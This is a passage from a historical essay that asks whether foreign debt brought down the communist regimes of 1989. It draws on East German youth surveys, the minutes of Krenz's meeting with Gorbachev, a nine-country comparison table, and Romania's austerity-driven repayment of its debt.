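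Repression in Poland eased between 1984 and 1988, which should have reduced the number of people who claimed to trust the government out of fear. Reported trust rose anyway, so fear is unlikely to explain the increase.

### East Germany's young people

East Germany is the hardest case for the theory. According to official figures, real incomes and the supply of consumer goods were still rising in the late 1980s. If people judged the government by whether they were better off than before, they should have stayed loyal.

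The state's youth research institute in Leipzig had surveyed pupils, apprentices, young workers and students since the late 1960s. Respondents filled in anonymous questionnaires in groups. The samples did not represent all young people, so its researchers matched the groups by education, sex and political activity when they compared years. The government kept the results secret until the autumn of 1989, so an unhappy apprentice could not learn how many others felt the same. This matters in models where people protest once enough others do.

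The table gives the percentage who felt strongly attached to East Germany.

| | 1975 | 1979 | 1983 | 1985 | 1986 | May 1988 | Oct. 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentices | 57 | 40 | 46 | 51 | 48 | 28 | 18 |
| Young workers | 53 | 38 | 55 | 57 | 46 | 32 | 19 |
| Students | 66 | 51 | 70 | 70 | 68 | 52 | 34 (Feb. 1989) |

Up to 1979 the questionnaire statement was "I am proud to be a citizen of our socialist state", and from 1983 it was "I feel closely attached to the GDR" (East Germany). The second is easier to agree with, which may explain part of the recovery in the early 1980s. The wording did not change during the collapse after 1985.

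An earlier internal report from the Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung, *Zur politisch-ideologischen Bewußtseinsentwicklung bei älteren Schülern und Lehrlingen* (1987), dates the decline differently. It reports that strong attachment to "my socialist fatherland" fell from 67% of second-year apprentices in 1971–75 to 30% in 1981–85, and from 75% to 40% among ninth-year pupils. The different wording may explain some of the disagreement, since people could like their country without liking socialism. In both series, young people were much less attached by the end than in the mid-1970s.

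*Zum Anlauf des "FDJ-Aufgebotes DDR 40"* (Förster, Lange and colleagues, 1988) is a more detailed study, based on an April 1988 survey of 1,769 young people for the official youth organisation, the FDJ. Only 31% felt attached to East Germany without reservation, and among school pupils only 15% did. The true overall share was probably lower, because 73% of party members felt fully attached and the sample of young workers contained about twice as many members as it should have.

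People may have become less afraid to answer truthfully, but this probably doesn't explain most of the fall in attachment to the country after 1985. The authorities also disapproved of religious belief, so a general loss of fear should have led more people to admit to it. Among apprentices, the share who called themselves religious rose only from 10% in 1984 to 16% in 1988, while the share who felt fully attached to the country fell by more than 30 percentage points between 1985 and late 1988. The comparison is imperfect because admitting to religious belief was less risky than criticising the state.

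### Shops, the West and being heard

Few apprentices thought that their own lives were getting worse. When the Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung asked them in 1987 about the previous two years, only 6% had never felt their standard of living improve, though just 14% had felt it very often. They were more dissatisfied with their lack of influence. Only 6% had very often felt that society wanted their opinion, and 21% never had. A quarter had never found that the FDJ represented their interests, although almost every young person belonged to it. White expected governments to win support through associations of this kind.

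Yet shortages mattered. When Förster and colleagues asked why people might leave the country, 42% mentioned poor supplies, high prices or bad service, while 27% mentioned travel restrictions. Political or ideological objections, family ties and personal freedom each came to 25%. The question was about other people's motives. Respondents could give several, so the political reasons together may well outweigh the economic ones. But in group interviews, even young people loyal to the party complained about supplies.

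The theory is still consistent with these results if people compared their lives with those of West Germans instead of with their own past. In 1987, 44% of apprentices credited West Germany with a high standard of living, and 22% credited East Germany with one. Only 5% credited West Germany with job security, compared with 69% for East Germany. By this standard, the East German government had delivered the security it promised but not the prosperity, even though consumption rose every year.

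The wealth gap with West Germany does not easily explain when young East Germans lost their attachment to their own state, because the gap already existed in the early 1970s, when that attachment was growing. Their exposure to West Germany did change. Between 1985 and 1988, the share of apprentices who watched West German television every day rose from 38% to 57%. That may be a symptom of lost attachment as much as a cause, since people who had stopped believing East German news had good reason to watch West German channels instead.

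### Gorbachev, repression and the nation

Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms fit the timing better. In 1984 half of all apprentices were fully convinced that socialism would prevail throughout the world, but by May 1988 only 10% were. East German living standards did not change fast enough to explain that drop. Between those years, Gorbachev had admitted how badly the Soviet economy was doing, and Honecker had refused to copy his reforms. Late in 1988, 83% of young people said they liked Gorbachev, as did 90% of party members. They now had an alternative that came from Moscow itself, so the government could not easily call it hostile. This meets Heller's test, as Solidarity had in Poland. The economy was still relevant, because Gorbachev's main argument for reform was that the old system no longer worked.

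Friedrich, the Leipzig institute's director, preferred a cultural explanation. In November 1988 he told the Politburo member Egon Krenz that young people had come to value themselves more highly and wanted to run their own lives (*Einige Reflexionen über geistig-kulturelle Prozesse in der DDR*, Friedrich 1988). He thought the causes were partly worldwide but admitted he could not explain them satisfactorily. He warned that unless the party became more open, people would move away from it to a threatening extent within one to three years. He also complained that officials still embellished their reports to superiors. In October 1989, when the exodus was well under way, *Einschätzung der politischen Lage unter der Jugend der DDR* (Aurich, Poßner and Schulz 1989), a paper for the Politburo by the leaders of the FDJ, used the institute's surveys.

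Repression kept people quiet but also gave them a grievance. The institute asked tenth-year pupils in Leipzig whether they agreed with how the state used its power. A quarter said no in 1981, nearly half in 1988 and 85% at the end of October 1989. The last survey came in the weeks after police had beaten demonstrators, when Honecker's fall had also made it safer to answer no.

Nationalism is harder to separate from the economy. In Poland it was strong throughout, and 89% of respondents definitely trusted the Polish-born pope in both surveys, so it cannot easily explain a change between them. In East Germany it seems to have followed events. In November 1989, when many hoped for a reformed socialism, 72% of pupils in the ninth and tenth years felt fully that they were citizens of East Germany, and 63% that they were Germans. By February 1990 the first figure had fallen to 44% and the second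 had risen to 72%. In the first free election, held soon afterwards, many voters cared more about getting the West German mark quickly than about keeping East Germany's social protections.

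## What leaders' records show about debt and the concessions of 1989

The public knew little about the debts, but leaders discussed them often, and some of what they said survives in minutes and memoirs. These records can show that a leader knew about the debt, and sometimes that he gave it as his reason for a decision, but not that he would have decided differently without it. A leader who wanted reform for other reasons, or who was afraid of the crowds, could still blame the debt. Private remarks made before a decision are therefore better evidence than a speech defending it afterwards, especially if the leader had nothing to gain from exaggerating.

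### Poland looks for partners

Some Polish communists had wanted to share the blame for austerity since the 1970s. In 1979 Mieczysław Rakowski, a magazine editor who later advised Jaruzelski, argued that the party should enter a "partnership" with society (Carolan 2024, *How to break a promise*). He said that if the Church and the trade unions took part in decisions, they would also bear "co-responsibility" for the results. Rakowski supported martial law two years later, but he was prime minister when the talks with Solidarity opened in February 1989.

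Debt made such partners more valuable. To pay its creditors, the government had to hold down consumption, but raising prices had led to strikes, and it had lost Western credit after suppressing Solidarity in 1981. If Solidarity's leaders accepted the price rises, the government might avoid both strikes and another crackdown. But Poland would have had costly food subsidies to cut even without debt, so debt was only part of the reason for seeking consent.

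Western creditors wanted political changes as well as money. In January 1982 the NATO governments, to which Poland owed much of its debt, asked it to end martial law, release political prisoners and resume talks with the Church and Solidarity. By the end of 1986 Jaruzelski had met the first two demands, and the United States lifted its remaining sanctions early in 1987. The IMF, which Poland had just rejoined, normally asked borrowers to cut subsidies and devalue their currencies. Solidarity nonetheless called itself probably the only union in the world to welcome the IMF, according to *How Capitalism Underwrote Its Own Stability in the Cold War*, a review in the magazine Damage of a book by the historian Fritz Bartel.

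The same review quotes Jaruzelski saying in 1989 that Poland could not restart its economy without Western loans and postponed repayments. He was defending his reforms at the time, so the statement is weak evidence of why he had chosen them. A remark Gorbachev made to the Soviet Politburo in 1986 is more convincing, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate an ally's dependence on the West. He said that his colleagues grumbled about Poland's dealings with the IMF, but asked what else the Poles could do with a debt of $30 billion. However, he was explaining only those dealings and did not mention Solidarity.

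Other members of the Polish leadership knew about the debt and still opposed the talks. Baltic Worlds' *When debt-ridden elites left the scene* (2009) reports that Jaruzelski and some of his closest colleagues had to threaten to resign before the party would accept the talks. The debt therefore did not force the decision. The talks came when they did because the strikes of August 1988 showed the government that it could not impose austerity alone.

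Jaruzelski's government did not mean to hand over power either. The agreement of April 1989 guaranteed the party and its allies 65% of the seats in the lower house of parliament, regardless of the vote. Solidarity also did not want to govern. In a review of Bartel's book, the historian Trecker recalls an American documentary of March 1990 in which a young Solidarity activist wanted to give power back to the communists so that they would discredit themselves. In the same film, the head of the official trade unions, a rival of Solidarity with good reason to resent the deal, claimed that the party had lost because it wanted to lose. But the reserved seats suggest that the party wanted Solidarity to share responsibility for the economy without controlling the government.

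### Hungary's border and West German money

Hungary's older leaders resisted the idea that debt left them no choice. Carolan reports that Fekete, the central banker who had obtained the emergency loans of 1982, told IMF officials in 1986 that severe austerity programmes damaged a country's future growth. In 1987 János Kádár, who had led the party since 1956, told a party meeting that Hungary was not close to insolvency and that much of the talk was "dramatization". Gorbachev later said that the IMF had given Kádár an ultimatum that year, threatening to suspend its loans. If so, Kádár discounted a serious warning. The party replaced him in May 1988.

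His successors took the debt more seriously, but it was not their only reason for giving up the party's monopoly. In the opening chapter of *Uncivil Society*, Stephen Kotkin and Jan Gross write that many Hungarian communists had lost interest in preserving the system. Some hoped to become property owners, and more had come to favour competing parties. They helped strengthen a weak opposition so they would have someone to negotiate with. On this evidence, debt was part of the background to a decision that many officials wanted for their own reasons.

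The opening of the border looks more like a concession Hungary might have made in return for money. Tens of thousands of East Germans were in Hungary in the summer of 1989, and a 1969 agreement obliged Hungary to stop them from travelling on to the West. On 25 August, Prime Minister Németh secretly met the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, near Bonn and told him that Hungary would let them leave. It did so on the night of 10–11 September. That autumn, West Germany backed new credits for Hungary, including DM 500 million from the federal government.

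The order of events is the main evidence for a bargain. Németh also described Hungary's economic difficulties at the August meeting, and Kohl promised to speak to the heads of two large West German banks. But both men later said that when Kohl asked what Hungary wanted in return, Németh replied that Hungary did not sell people. Admitting to a sale would have embarrassed them both, so their matching accounts are only weak evidence against a bargain.

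The size of the loan is better evidence against a sale. The DM 500 million (about $270 million) equaled roughly three months of Hungary's net interest payments, and West Germany had lent twice as much in October 1987, when there were no refugees to bargain over. Hungary had also joined the United Nations refugee convention in March 1989, which made it harder to send people back by force. A hard-currency shortage did have a smaller effect on the border. Németh said he dropped its worn-out alarm system from the budget partly because the replacement materials would have had to come from the West.

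Németh probably did not need to ask for anything in return for opening the border. He knew that Hungary would soon need more West German credit and that Kohl would be grateful. Hungary's debt therefore gave him a reason to please Bonn, but he had other reasons to open the border, and these accounts do not show that he would have kept it closed without the loan.

### Krenz in Moscow

Egon Krenz went to Moscow on 1 November 1989, the day after the East German Politburo discussed the Schürer report. His delegation's minutes survive in translation as the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Egon Krenz* (1989). Krenz told Gorbachev that East Germany's debt would reach $26.5 billion by the end of the year. The country would earn $5.9 billion in hard currency in 1989 and spend $18 billion, so it had to borrow the remaining $12.1 billion. Interest would take $4.5 billion. If East Germans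 had to live on what they produced, their standard of living would fall by 30% at once, which he called politically impossible. These were the Schürer report's inflated figures converted into dollars, and Krenz presumably believed them.

Gorbachev had said a little earlier that Moscow knew the real state of the East German economy, but the figures astonished him and he asked whether they were exact. He told Krenz that he had once tried to discuss the debt with Honecker, who replied curtly that there was no such problem. He had met similar secrecy at home. In the early 1980s the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had asked him to examine the economy, but he was told to back off when he tried to learn the full truth.

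Gorbachev advised Krenz to start preparing East Germans to hear that they had been living beyond their means, because Krenz could not yet be blamed for it. He suggested that the East German mark might gradually become convertible, and that East Germany should keep developing its relations with West Germany but avoid a "total embrace". Krenz reminded Gorbachev that East Germany was in a sense the Soviet Union's child, and that a parent should acknowledge paternity.

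Gorbachev offered Krenz modest material help. He said that Soviet raw materials would keep coming, although domestic problems had forced Moscow to cancel 2 million tonnes of oil. Krenz asked him to consider sending more natural gas and wanted an agreement on more Lada cars, since shortages of consumer goods were adding to public anger. In the minutes, Gorbachev promises neither. The published translation omits passages around the discussion of the debt, so Krenz may also have asked for money. The Soviet record is less useful for checking this because it is much shorter and concentrates on Gorbachev, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

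Krenz told Gorbachev that the economy was limiting the leadership's options in urgent political decisions, but he gave other reasons for the decisions themselves. He said he decided to act against Honecker after seeing that Honecker could not, or would not, understand Gorbachev's warnings in October. By his account, the Politburo had never discussed such an economic analysis before 31 October, two weeks after it removed Honecker. He said the government would not use the police against demonstrators because political problems needed political solutions, and he did not mention creditors when explaining this.

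Debt affected the plan to let people travel. Krenz intended to give almost every citizen the right to a passport and visa, but told Gorbachev that the state could not supply travellers with enough Western money. The shortage made the concession less useful to the people it was meant to satisfy, but nothing Krenz said suggests that the shortage was why he offered it.

A week later West Germany made credit explicitly conditional on political reform. Schalck had gone to Bonn to ask for loans, and on 8 November Kohl told the West German parliament that he would provide substantial aid if the East German party gave up its monopoly on power and allowed free elections. The border opened the next evening because Günter Schabowski, speaking for the party, announced new travel rules too early at a press conference, an accident that Kohl's terms cannot explain. The terms may have mattered more on 1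 December, when the East German parliament removed the party's leading role from the constitution, but by then crowds across the country were demanding the same thing.

On the day the Wall opened, Schalck complained that the balance of payments prevented the leadership from making necessary political decisions. But Carolan notes that Schalck had himself overstated the debt to make other officials accept a smaller trade deficit, so his complaint is better evidence of what he wanted his colleagues to believe than of how far debt really limited their choices.

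### Oil and the limits of Soviet help

Gorbachev was blunter about Poland than about East Germany. He told Krenz it was absurd to think the Soviet Union could support 40 million Poles. By his account, Gierek had borrowed $48 billion, and Poland had since repaid $52 billion but still owed $49 billion. His figures are higher than the usual estimates of Polish debt, but a country that postponed interest payments year after year could plausibly repay more than it had borrowed and still owe about as much.

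The Soviet Union had long been trying to reduce the cost of its allies. While the world oil price was rising in the 1970s, it lost money on every barrel it sold them under the averaging rule. Damage quotes a Soviet foreign trade minister asking East German officials how he could explain to his own people that the Soviet Union was selling oil at 30 roubles below the world price. Trecker adds that Soviet oil production began to stagnate in the mid-1970s. Moscow first stopped increasing its deliveries and then cut them.

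After the oil price fell in 1986, the pricing rule began to favor the Soviet Union on paper. Suppose oil had cost $28 a barrel for four years and then fell to $14 in the fifth. The allies would pay the five-year average of about $25, much more than the world price. But they paid mainly in machinery and transferable roubles, and Moscow needed dollars to buy grain. At $28 a barrel, it could earn $1 billion by selling about 36 million barrels in the West. At $14, it had to sell about 71 million, and every barrel it sent to East Germany reduced the amount it could sell for dollars.

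The Soviet Union itself began to depend on Western lenders. Kotkin (2010), in *Bank Run on Communism*, calls this borrowing from capitalists to satisfy consumers in a socialist country catching the "Polish disease". American Affairs reports that the fall in the oil price raised the country's foreign debt by 45%. Bartel argues that Soviet leaders had to choose between imposing austerity at home to slow the loss of their empire and letting the empire go to avoid austerity.

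Trecker objects that Moscow was already pressing its allies to rely more on themselves in the early 1960s, long before the oil shocks. Moscow therefore wanted to spend less on them before it ran short of money, but falling income gave it less choice about doing so. The shortage explains why Gorbachev could offer Krenz so little, but it is a much weaker explanation for why he left Soviet troops in their barracks. The troops were already stationed in East Germany, and using them would have required little hard currency at first, although the Soviet Union might have lost its Western credit as a result.

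### Bartel on broken promises

Bartel's book *The Triumph of Broken Promises* (2022) places these decisions in a wider argument about governments in East and West. After the Second World War, both promised their people secure jobs and rising living standards. When growth slowed in the 1970s, neither could keep these promises, and both borrowed to delay breaking them. Western governments ran into trouble with investors sooner and imposed austerity first. High interest rates then drew money into the United States, and the Eastern bloc found it much harder to borrow. By the time communist governments had to break their promises, they lacked the legitimacy to do it.

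According to a review in Phenomenal World, Bartel thinks Western governments had several advantages. They claimed to influence the economy but not to control it, so they had promised less and could blame markets for bad news. Elections let voters punish a party without overthrowing the system, and let a new government disown the old one's policies. Free-market ideology also helped leaders such as Margaret Thatcher present austerity as a good thing.

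Bartel compares Britain with Poland. Strikes, inflation and a currency crisis in the 1970s convinced many British voters that the old economic policies had failed, and in 1979 they elected Thatcher to change them. Poland also had strikes and a payments crisis, but Poles blamed the regime because it had claimed to run everything. Communists did try to justify inequality. Károly Grósz, who later replaced Kádár in Hungary, said that Marxism had never stood for equal incomes, only equal opportunity, but in December 1986 he admitted that Hungarian society still barely tolerated growing differences.

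On this account, Eastern leaders tried persuasion and failed. Force might have kept order, but it would have frightened lenders. If lenders had then refused to renew old loans, even harsher austerity would have been necessary. The leaders therefore gave up power so that more legitimate governments could impose the austerity. In the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview *U.S. foreign policy, Cold War history, and history of capitalism* (2024), Bartel says the IMF's archives convinced him that such pressures had caused the revolutions of 1989. He also says debt relief could have solved many of the financial problems and perhaps prolonged the Cold War.

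Bartel's argument fits Poland best. Rakowski's "co-responsibility" is very close to Bartel's idea, and Rakowski proposed it in advance. The argument fits Hungary only in part, because many reformers there also valued party competition for its own sake. It fits East Germany poorly. Krenz said a cut in living standards was politically impossible, as Bartel would expect, but he had no plan to give up power to impose one. He told Gorbachev that the answer had to be found in socialism, and his party lost control before it settled on a programme.

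Damage criticises Bartel for leaving it unclear whether ideology or economic structure decided the outcome. Western workers may have accepted austerity because unemployment and defeated strikes had weakened them, not because anyone had persuaded them it was good for them. Communist economies may have failed because nothing in them rewarded firms for using fewer workers and materials, whatever their leaders believed. This objection is serious for Bartel's account of the West but weaker against his account of Poland, where workers were still strong enough to strike and the government needed their consent whether or not it had a suitable ideology.

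Carolan raises a different objection, that it is odd to say communists failed because they lacked society's trust if breaking promises means avoiding responsibility for society as a whole. Rakowski's plan suggests an answer. A government that nobody trusts cannot shift the blame just by pointing to hard times. It needs a partner that people do trust, which in Poland meant Solidarity or the Church.

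Trecker thinks that Bartel gives too much weight to financial markets and not enough to the people who governed Eastern Europe. In his view, the main problem was that these countries could not make good use of the Western technology they had bought. The two arguments are compatible, because that failure explains why the countries could not repay their loans, while tighter credit helps explain why the trouble became acute in the early 1980s. Trecker's point about the people in charge is harder to answer, since Jaruzelski had to overrule colleagues who faced the same creditors, and Kádár disagreed that there was an emergency.

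### Kotkin's Ponzi scheme and the bank run

Kotkin also treats debt as central, but he blames the rulers more. In a passage of *Uncivil Society* reproduced in Far Outliers' *1989* (2023), he writes that they borrowed from the West "to avoid making hard choices" and then had to borrow more to repay the old loans, as in a Ponzi scheme. Borrowing let them buy consumer goods without sharing power. By "uncivil society" he means the party and state officials and their families, perhaps 5–7% of the population. The officials had promoted obedient subordinates over able ones for so long that they could no longer correct their mistakes.

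The comparison to a Ponzi scheme is only partly right. A Ponzi scheme has no real business and collapses when new investors stop paying in. Eastern European states did earn hard currency, and solvent governments also replace old loans with new ones. Hungary came closest to the comparison in the 1980s, when it borrowed mostly to service earlier debt, but it is not among the three countries that Kotkin and Gross study in detail, which are East Germany, Romania and Poland. Poland's government lasted eight years after losing most of its access to new bank loans in 1981. East Germany had reserves that its planners did not know about. Poland halved its Western imports and Hungary cut investment and real wages, although *Communist Eastern Europe* (Stanford University, 2009), the abstract of a talk by the two historians, claims that the rulers did nothing as the loan crisis deepened.

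Kotkin also compares the collapse to a bank run. A police state cannot arrest everyone on the same day, just as a bank cannot pay all its depositors at once, and both survive because people do not expect everyone else to act together. This helps to explain how large crowds could appear in East Germany, where there was hardly any organised opposition. The explanation does not depend on foreign debt, since a solvent dictatorship could suffer the same kind of run.

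Debt may have weakened the rulers' will to resist. According to Baltic Worlds, Kotkin and Gross think that once the regimes had run out of economic options, they no longer saw any sense in using their security forces. Asked whether a lack of legitimacy had been decisive, Kotkin and Gross replied that the regimes had lacked it for years, whereas the economy had deteriorated rapidly in the 1980s. This reply is fair if one accepts that legitimacy had always been missing, but it is less convincing for Poland, where the economy had been growing again since the middle of the decade.

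The timing in East Germany also counts against explanations that centre on debt. Dublin Review of Books' *Out of the Ice* (2009) describes how the Leipzig demonstrations grew from just over a thousand people in September to 70,000 in the second week of October. The Stasi chief had threatened to use his special troops, but they stood by and let the crowd pass, about three weeks before the Politburo discussed the Schürer report. The review argues that, whatever the state of the economy, the rulers would not have given up power without this growing pressure from below.

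### Gorbachev's choices

Kotkin does not claim that debt alone brought down the regimes. He writes that Gorbachev precipitated the collapse by withdrawing Soviet protection, a step meant to push the allies to reform. Few Eastern European leaders wanted to follow Gorbachev's example, and the withdrawal exposed how badly they had managed their countries. According to American Affairs, the historian Vladislav Zubok gives Gorbachev a still larger role, arguing that his reforms, rather than the faults they were meant to correct, brought down the Soviet system.

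Bartel can reply that Gorbachev was choosing under economic pressure. When he accepted German unification, West Germany gave the Soviet Union more than DM 20 billion in grants and subsidised loans, tied to the peaceful withdrawal of its army. Phenomenal World interprets this as a sign that he preferred the rewards of withdrawal to violence abroad or austerity at home. But the two governments agreed on those payments in 1990, so they help explain why he let East Germany go after the Wall opened much more than why he had not intervened in Poland in the summer of 1989.

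At the end of his talk with Krenz, Gorbachev spoke about the Soviet Union, where some people wanted private property and others wanted to return to the old command system. He said with great determination that he would not let the conflict lead to civil war or bloodshed. He said this privately to an ally and gave no economic reason. That does not rule out an economic motive, but a Soviet leader with the same debts and fewer scruples about violence could have given Krenz different advice about the crowds.

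## Comparing indebted and debt-free regimes

Communist governments entered 1989 with very different debts and some of them survived, so comparing countries is another way to judge how much debt mattered. If debt was necessary for collapse, no regime without it should have fallen, and if debt was sufficient, every heavily indebted regime should have. A single exception refutes either claim. A precondition only has to make collapse more likely, so indebted regimes need only have fallen more often than the others.

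### Nine communist states

The table gives each country's hard-currency debt relative to what it could earn from exports. Growth percentages are based on Western estimates of GDP. The import column gives the volume of all imports in 1983, with 1980 as 100, and shows how far each country had cut back after Western banks stopped lending. Its figures are United Nations estimates that Tyson reproduces. The entries for Cuba and North Korea are rough because both governments published little that economists could check.

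| Country | Debt in the late 1980s | Growth in the 1980s | Imports, 1983 | Payment record | Fate by the end of 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Very heavy | 0.6% a year | 75 | Rescheduled repeatedly from 1981 | Party lost power in 1989 |
| Hungary | Very heavy | 0.9% a year | 104 | Never rescheduled | Party gave up its monopoly in 1989, lost free elections in 1990 |
| East Germany | Heavy, but less than its leaders believed | Slow | 99 | Never rescheduled | Party lost its monopoly in 1989, state joined West Germany in 1990 |
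| Czechoslovakia | Light | 1.3% a year | 98 | Paid on time | Party lost power in 1989 |
| Bulgaria | Heavy | Slow | 119 | Paid until March 1990 | Party ousted its leader in 1989, lost power after free elections |
| Romania | Almost none by 1989 | Slow | 77 | Rescheduled in 1982–83, then repaid everything | Violent revolution in 1989 |
| Cuba | Heavy | Moderate until 1985, then very slow | – | Stopped paying Western creditors in 1986 | Party still in power |
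| North Korea | Heavy | Slow, no reliable figures | – | Defaulted in the 1970s | Party still in power |
| China | Light | Above 9% a year | – | Paid on time | Party still in power after using the army in 1989 |

Debt was neither necessary nor sufficient for a regime to fall. Czechoslovakia owed little and Romania almost nothing, yet both regimes fell, while Cuba and North Korea stopped paying their creditors and stayed in power. On a simple count, indebted regimes fell at the same rate as the others, four of six compared with two of three. But there are so few cases that counting Romania as indebted, because of what it had owed earlier in the decade, gives indebted regimes the higher rate, five of seven compared with one of two.

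Slow growth is a stronger candidate than debt for a necessary condition, since all six regimes that fell had it. It was not sufficient, because the regimes in North Korea and Cuba survived even though North Korea's economy was also doing badly and Cuba's had almost stopped growing by the late 1980s. China was the only country in the table that grew fast, so the table cannot show whether growth or something else unusual about China protected its government.

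The severity of the cutbacks in the early 1980s does not predict the outcome either. By 1983 Poland and Romania were importing about a quarter less than in 1980 and Bulgaria 19% more, yet all three regimes fell within about four months of one another in 1989. Poland's government also survived for about seven years after the worst of its contraction. General poverty does not explain the outcome any better. In the 1989 income estimates that Grieveson and colleagues quote, Romania ranks with Poland near Portugal, and Bulgaria near Greece, well below Czechoslovakia.

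### Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria

Czechoslovakia is the strongest evidence against explanations that depend on foreign creditors. Its government did not need new Western loans to repay old ones. Its industry was falling behind the West, but that did not force it to act by any particular date. Its leaders gave way in November 1989, after the Berlin Wall opened, when they could no longer count on Soviet troops. Soviet intervention had brought these leaders to power after 1968, so they had more reason than most to fear losing that support.

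Bulgaria's debt had grown to around $10 billion by 1989, more than double what it owed in 1978. The debt led to a payments crisis, but Bulgaria did not stop paying its creditors until March 1990, four months after Zhivkov's colleagues removed him. Party leaders who knew the accounts may have wanted a new leader before the money ran out. They also had other reasons, including Zhivkov's campaign against the Turkish minority, which had driven more than 300,000 people out of the country in the summer of 1989. The party then changed its name and won a free election in June 1990, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that economic failure had left it without popular support.

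### The regimes that survived

Cuba and North Korea still had Soviet help in 1989, so the severe test of their governments came later, when that help ended. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third between 1989 and 1993, a much deeper fall than Bulgaria, Hungary or Czechoslovakia had suffered under communism. North Korea had a famine in the mid-1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Both governments survived, so economic collapse combined with the loss of Soviet support was not sufficient to bring down a communist government either.

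Default may even have made these governments less vulnerable, because a government that has already lost its credit has little more to lose by offending lenders, while Hungary's leaders had to persuade bankers to renew their loans every year. But the survivors differed from the East Europeans in other ways that probably mattered more. The Cuban government had come to power through its own revolution and could present American hostility as a threat to the nation. Many discontented Cubans had left for the United States. North Korea's government controlled travel and information so tightly that few people there could have known about the protests in Leipzig.

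Vietnam is a similar case. It was in arrears to the IMF from the mid-1980s, and prices rose by several hundred per cent in 1986, yet the Communist Party stayed in power and introduced market reforms.

China could easily have had a debt problem. Milanović recalls that around 1978 its leader, Hua Guofeng, wanted to restart growth by borrowing from the West to build industry, as East European countries had done. Chinese delegations later visited Hungary and Yugoslavia and were unimpressed by their slow growth and high inflation. Milanović guesses that the delegations also learned to be wary of debt, and he thinks China may have just been lucky to reform later.

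Despite fast growth, China faced mass protests in the spring of 1989, when crowds filled Beijing's central square after a year of high inflation. The government used the army against them. Growth may have helped the government afterwards. Milanović contrasts China, where the violence turned people's energies from politics to economic development, with Poland, where martial law left Jaruzelski's position unresolved. After suppressing its opponents, the Polish government still had to ask workers to accept lower living standards, while the Chinese government could soon offer higher ones.

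### How Romania repaid its debt

Romania's debts came largely from oil. According to the CIA's *Romania* (1986), a secret assessment of the country's finances, Nicolae Ceaușescu had built refineries able to process 600,000 to 700,000 barrels a day. Domestic oil production peaked at 308,000 barrels a day in 1976 and then fell, so Romania had to import crude. Unlike its neighbours, it received little cheap oil from the Soviet Union. Its oil trade went from a small surplus in 1976 to a deficit of $1.5 billion by 1980. Romania's total debt reached $10.2 billion in 1981, nearly three times its level in 1977.

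Western banks, alarmed by Poland, then withdrew their credit. Romania fell behind on its payments, the IMF suspended a loan it had just granted, and the government had to reschedule its debt in 1982 and 1983. The IMF wanted changes to prices, exchange rates and interest rates, and more information about the economy. CIA analysts thought Ceaușescu found these conditions humiliating and decided to pay off the whole debt by the end of the decade so that no foreigner could interfere again.

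Ceaușescu's decision to pay off Romania's foreign debt was unusual. *The strange case of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu* (Georgescu, 2023) notes that more than 30 developing countries defaulted or restructured their debts in the early 1980s. *Sovereign Debt, Austerity, and Regime Change* (Ban, 2012) attributes the decision to Ceaușescu's ideas, which combined nationalism with a Stalinist belief in heavy industry. He concluded from the crisis that a country could not borrow for development and still decide its own policies. Poland and Hungary faced a similar rise in interest rates but responded differently, which supports Ban's view that the shock did not dictate the response.

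The government planned to get the money by exporting more, but it got almost all of it by importing less. The figures below are CIA figures for trade with non-socialist countries, in billions of dollars.

| | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Imports | 8.0 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Balance | −1.6 | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +2.1 |

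Romania earned no more from exports to the West in 1984 than in 1980, although it was shipping more goods. The prices of these exports had fallen by nearly a third relative to the prices of its imports. Imports of machinery and farm products fell by more than two thirds. The government kept buying crude oil because refined products were its main source of hard currency.

Interest took a large part of Romania's trade surpluses. In the agency's yearly figures for all hard-currency trade, these surpluses totaled about $6.8 billion between 1982 and 1985, and Romania paid about $3 billion of that in net interest. The remaining $3.8 billion or so is close to the fall in its debt over the same period, from $10.2 billion to $6.6 billion.

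### Who paid for it

Ceaușescu cut consumption before investment, while other indebted governments in the region cut investment first because they feared unrest. The CIA estimated that Romania's real investment in 1981–84 was almost the same as in the previous four years, while living standards fell by at least 20%. The state began rationing sugar, flour and cooking oil in late 1981 and later cut the rations by about a quarter. Meanwhile, the share of the country's cooking oil that was exported rose from 18% to 30%. Officials claimed that Romanians ate about 60 kilograms of meat per person a year, but CIA analysts put the figure at less than half that.

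Households also lost much of their heat and light. Between 1983 and 1985 the government ordered them to cut their energy use by up to 75%. Each could use only one 15-watt bulb and one appliance, and the police inspected homes and sometimes plastered over the sockets. In the cold winter of 1984–85 the authorities turned off gas and electricity in residential districts for days at a time. Infant mortality between November 1984 and January 1985 was 35% higher than in the first nine months of 1984. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the shortages because the earlier period included summer. But Romania's overall death rate had also risen much faster than those of neighbouring countries since 1980.

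Van Frausum, Gehmann and Gross instead find that fixed investment fell more than private consumption, by 4% as a share of national income compared with at least 2%. The two accounts may cover different years, and consumption's share of national income does not measure how far consumption fell in absolute terms or how much quality declined when shops replaced meat with bones and offal. The agency's analysts had to reconstruct consumption from scattered evidence, which weakens their estimate. Tyson warns that Romanian statistics contain large gaps and contradictions, and that most experts thought they overstated living standards.

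The cuts also made it harder to earn hard currency. Farmers received less fuel, fertiliser and animal feed, and produced less food for export. The oil industry stopped importing spare parts, and the Romanian press complained in 1985 that drilling equipment was wearing out 40% sooner. East German, Polish and Western buyers refused Romanian machines because of their poor quality.

In 1986 CIA analysts thought Romania would be unable to keep earning the surpluses it needed to service its debt, and the country was already asking banks for more time. They also expected the security police to keep protest in check, and saw no threat to Ceaușescu's control. Their debt forecast proved wrong, but the police did contain protest for another three years. In November 1987 workers in Brașov, angry about pay cuts, stormed the local party headquarters, and the authorities suppressed the revolt.

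### After the last payment

Ceaușescu announced on 31 March 1989 that Romania had paid off its foreign debt. Ţiu, in *Achitarea datoriei externe. Ultimul proiect grandios al lui Ceaușescu*, puts the payments over the previous ten years at $12 billion. Romanians had good reason to expect more food and heating now that the payments had stopped.

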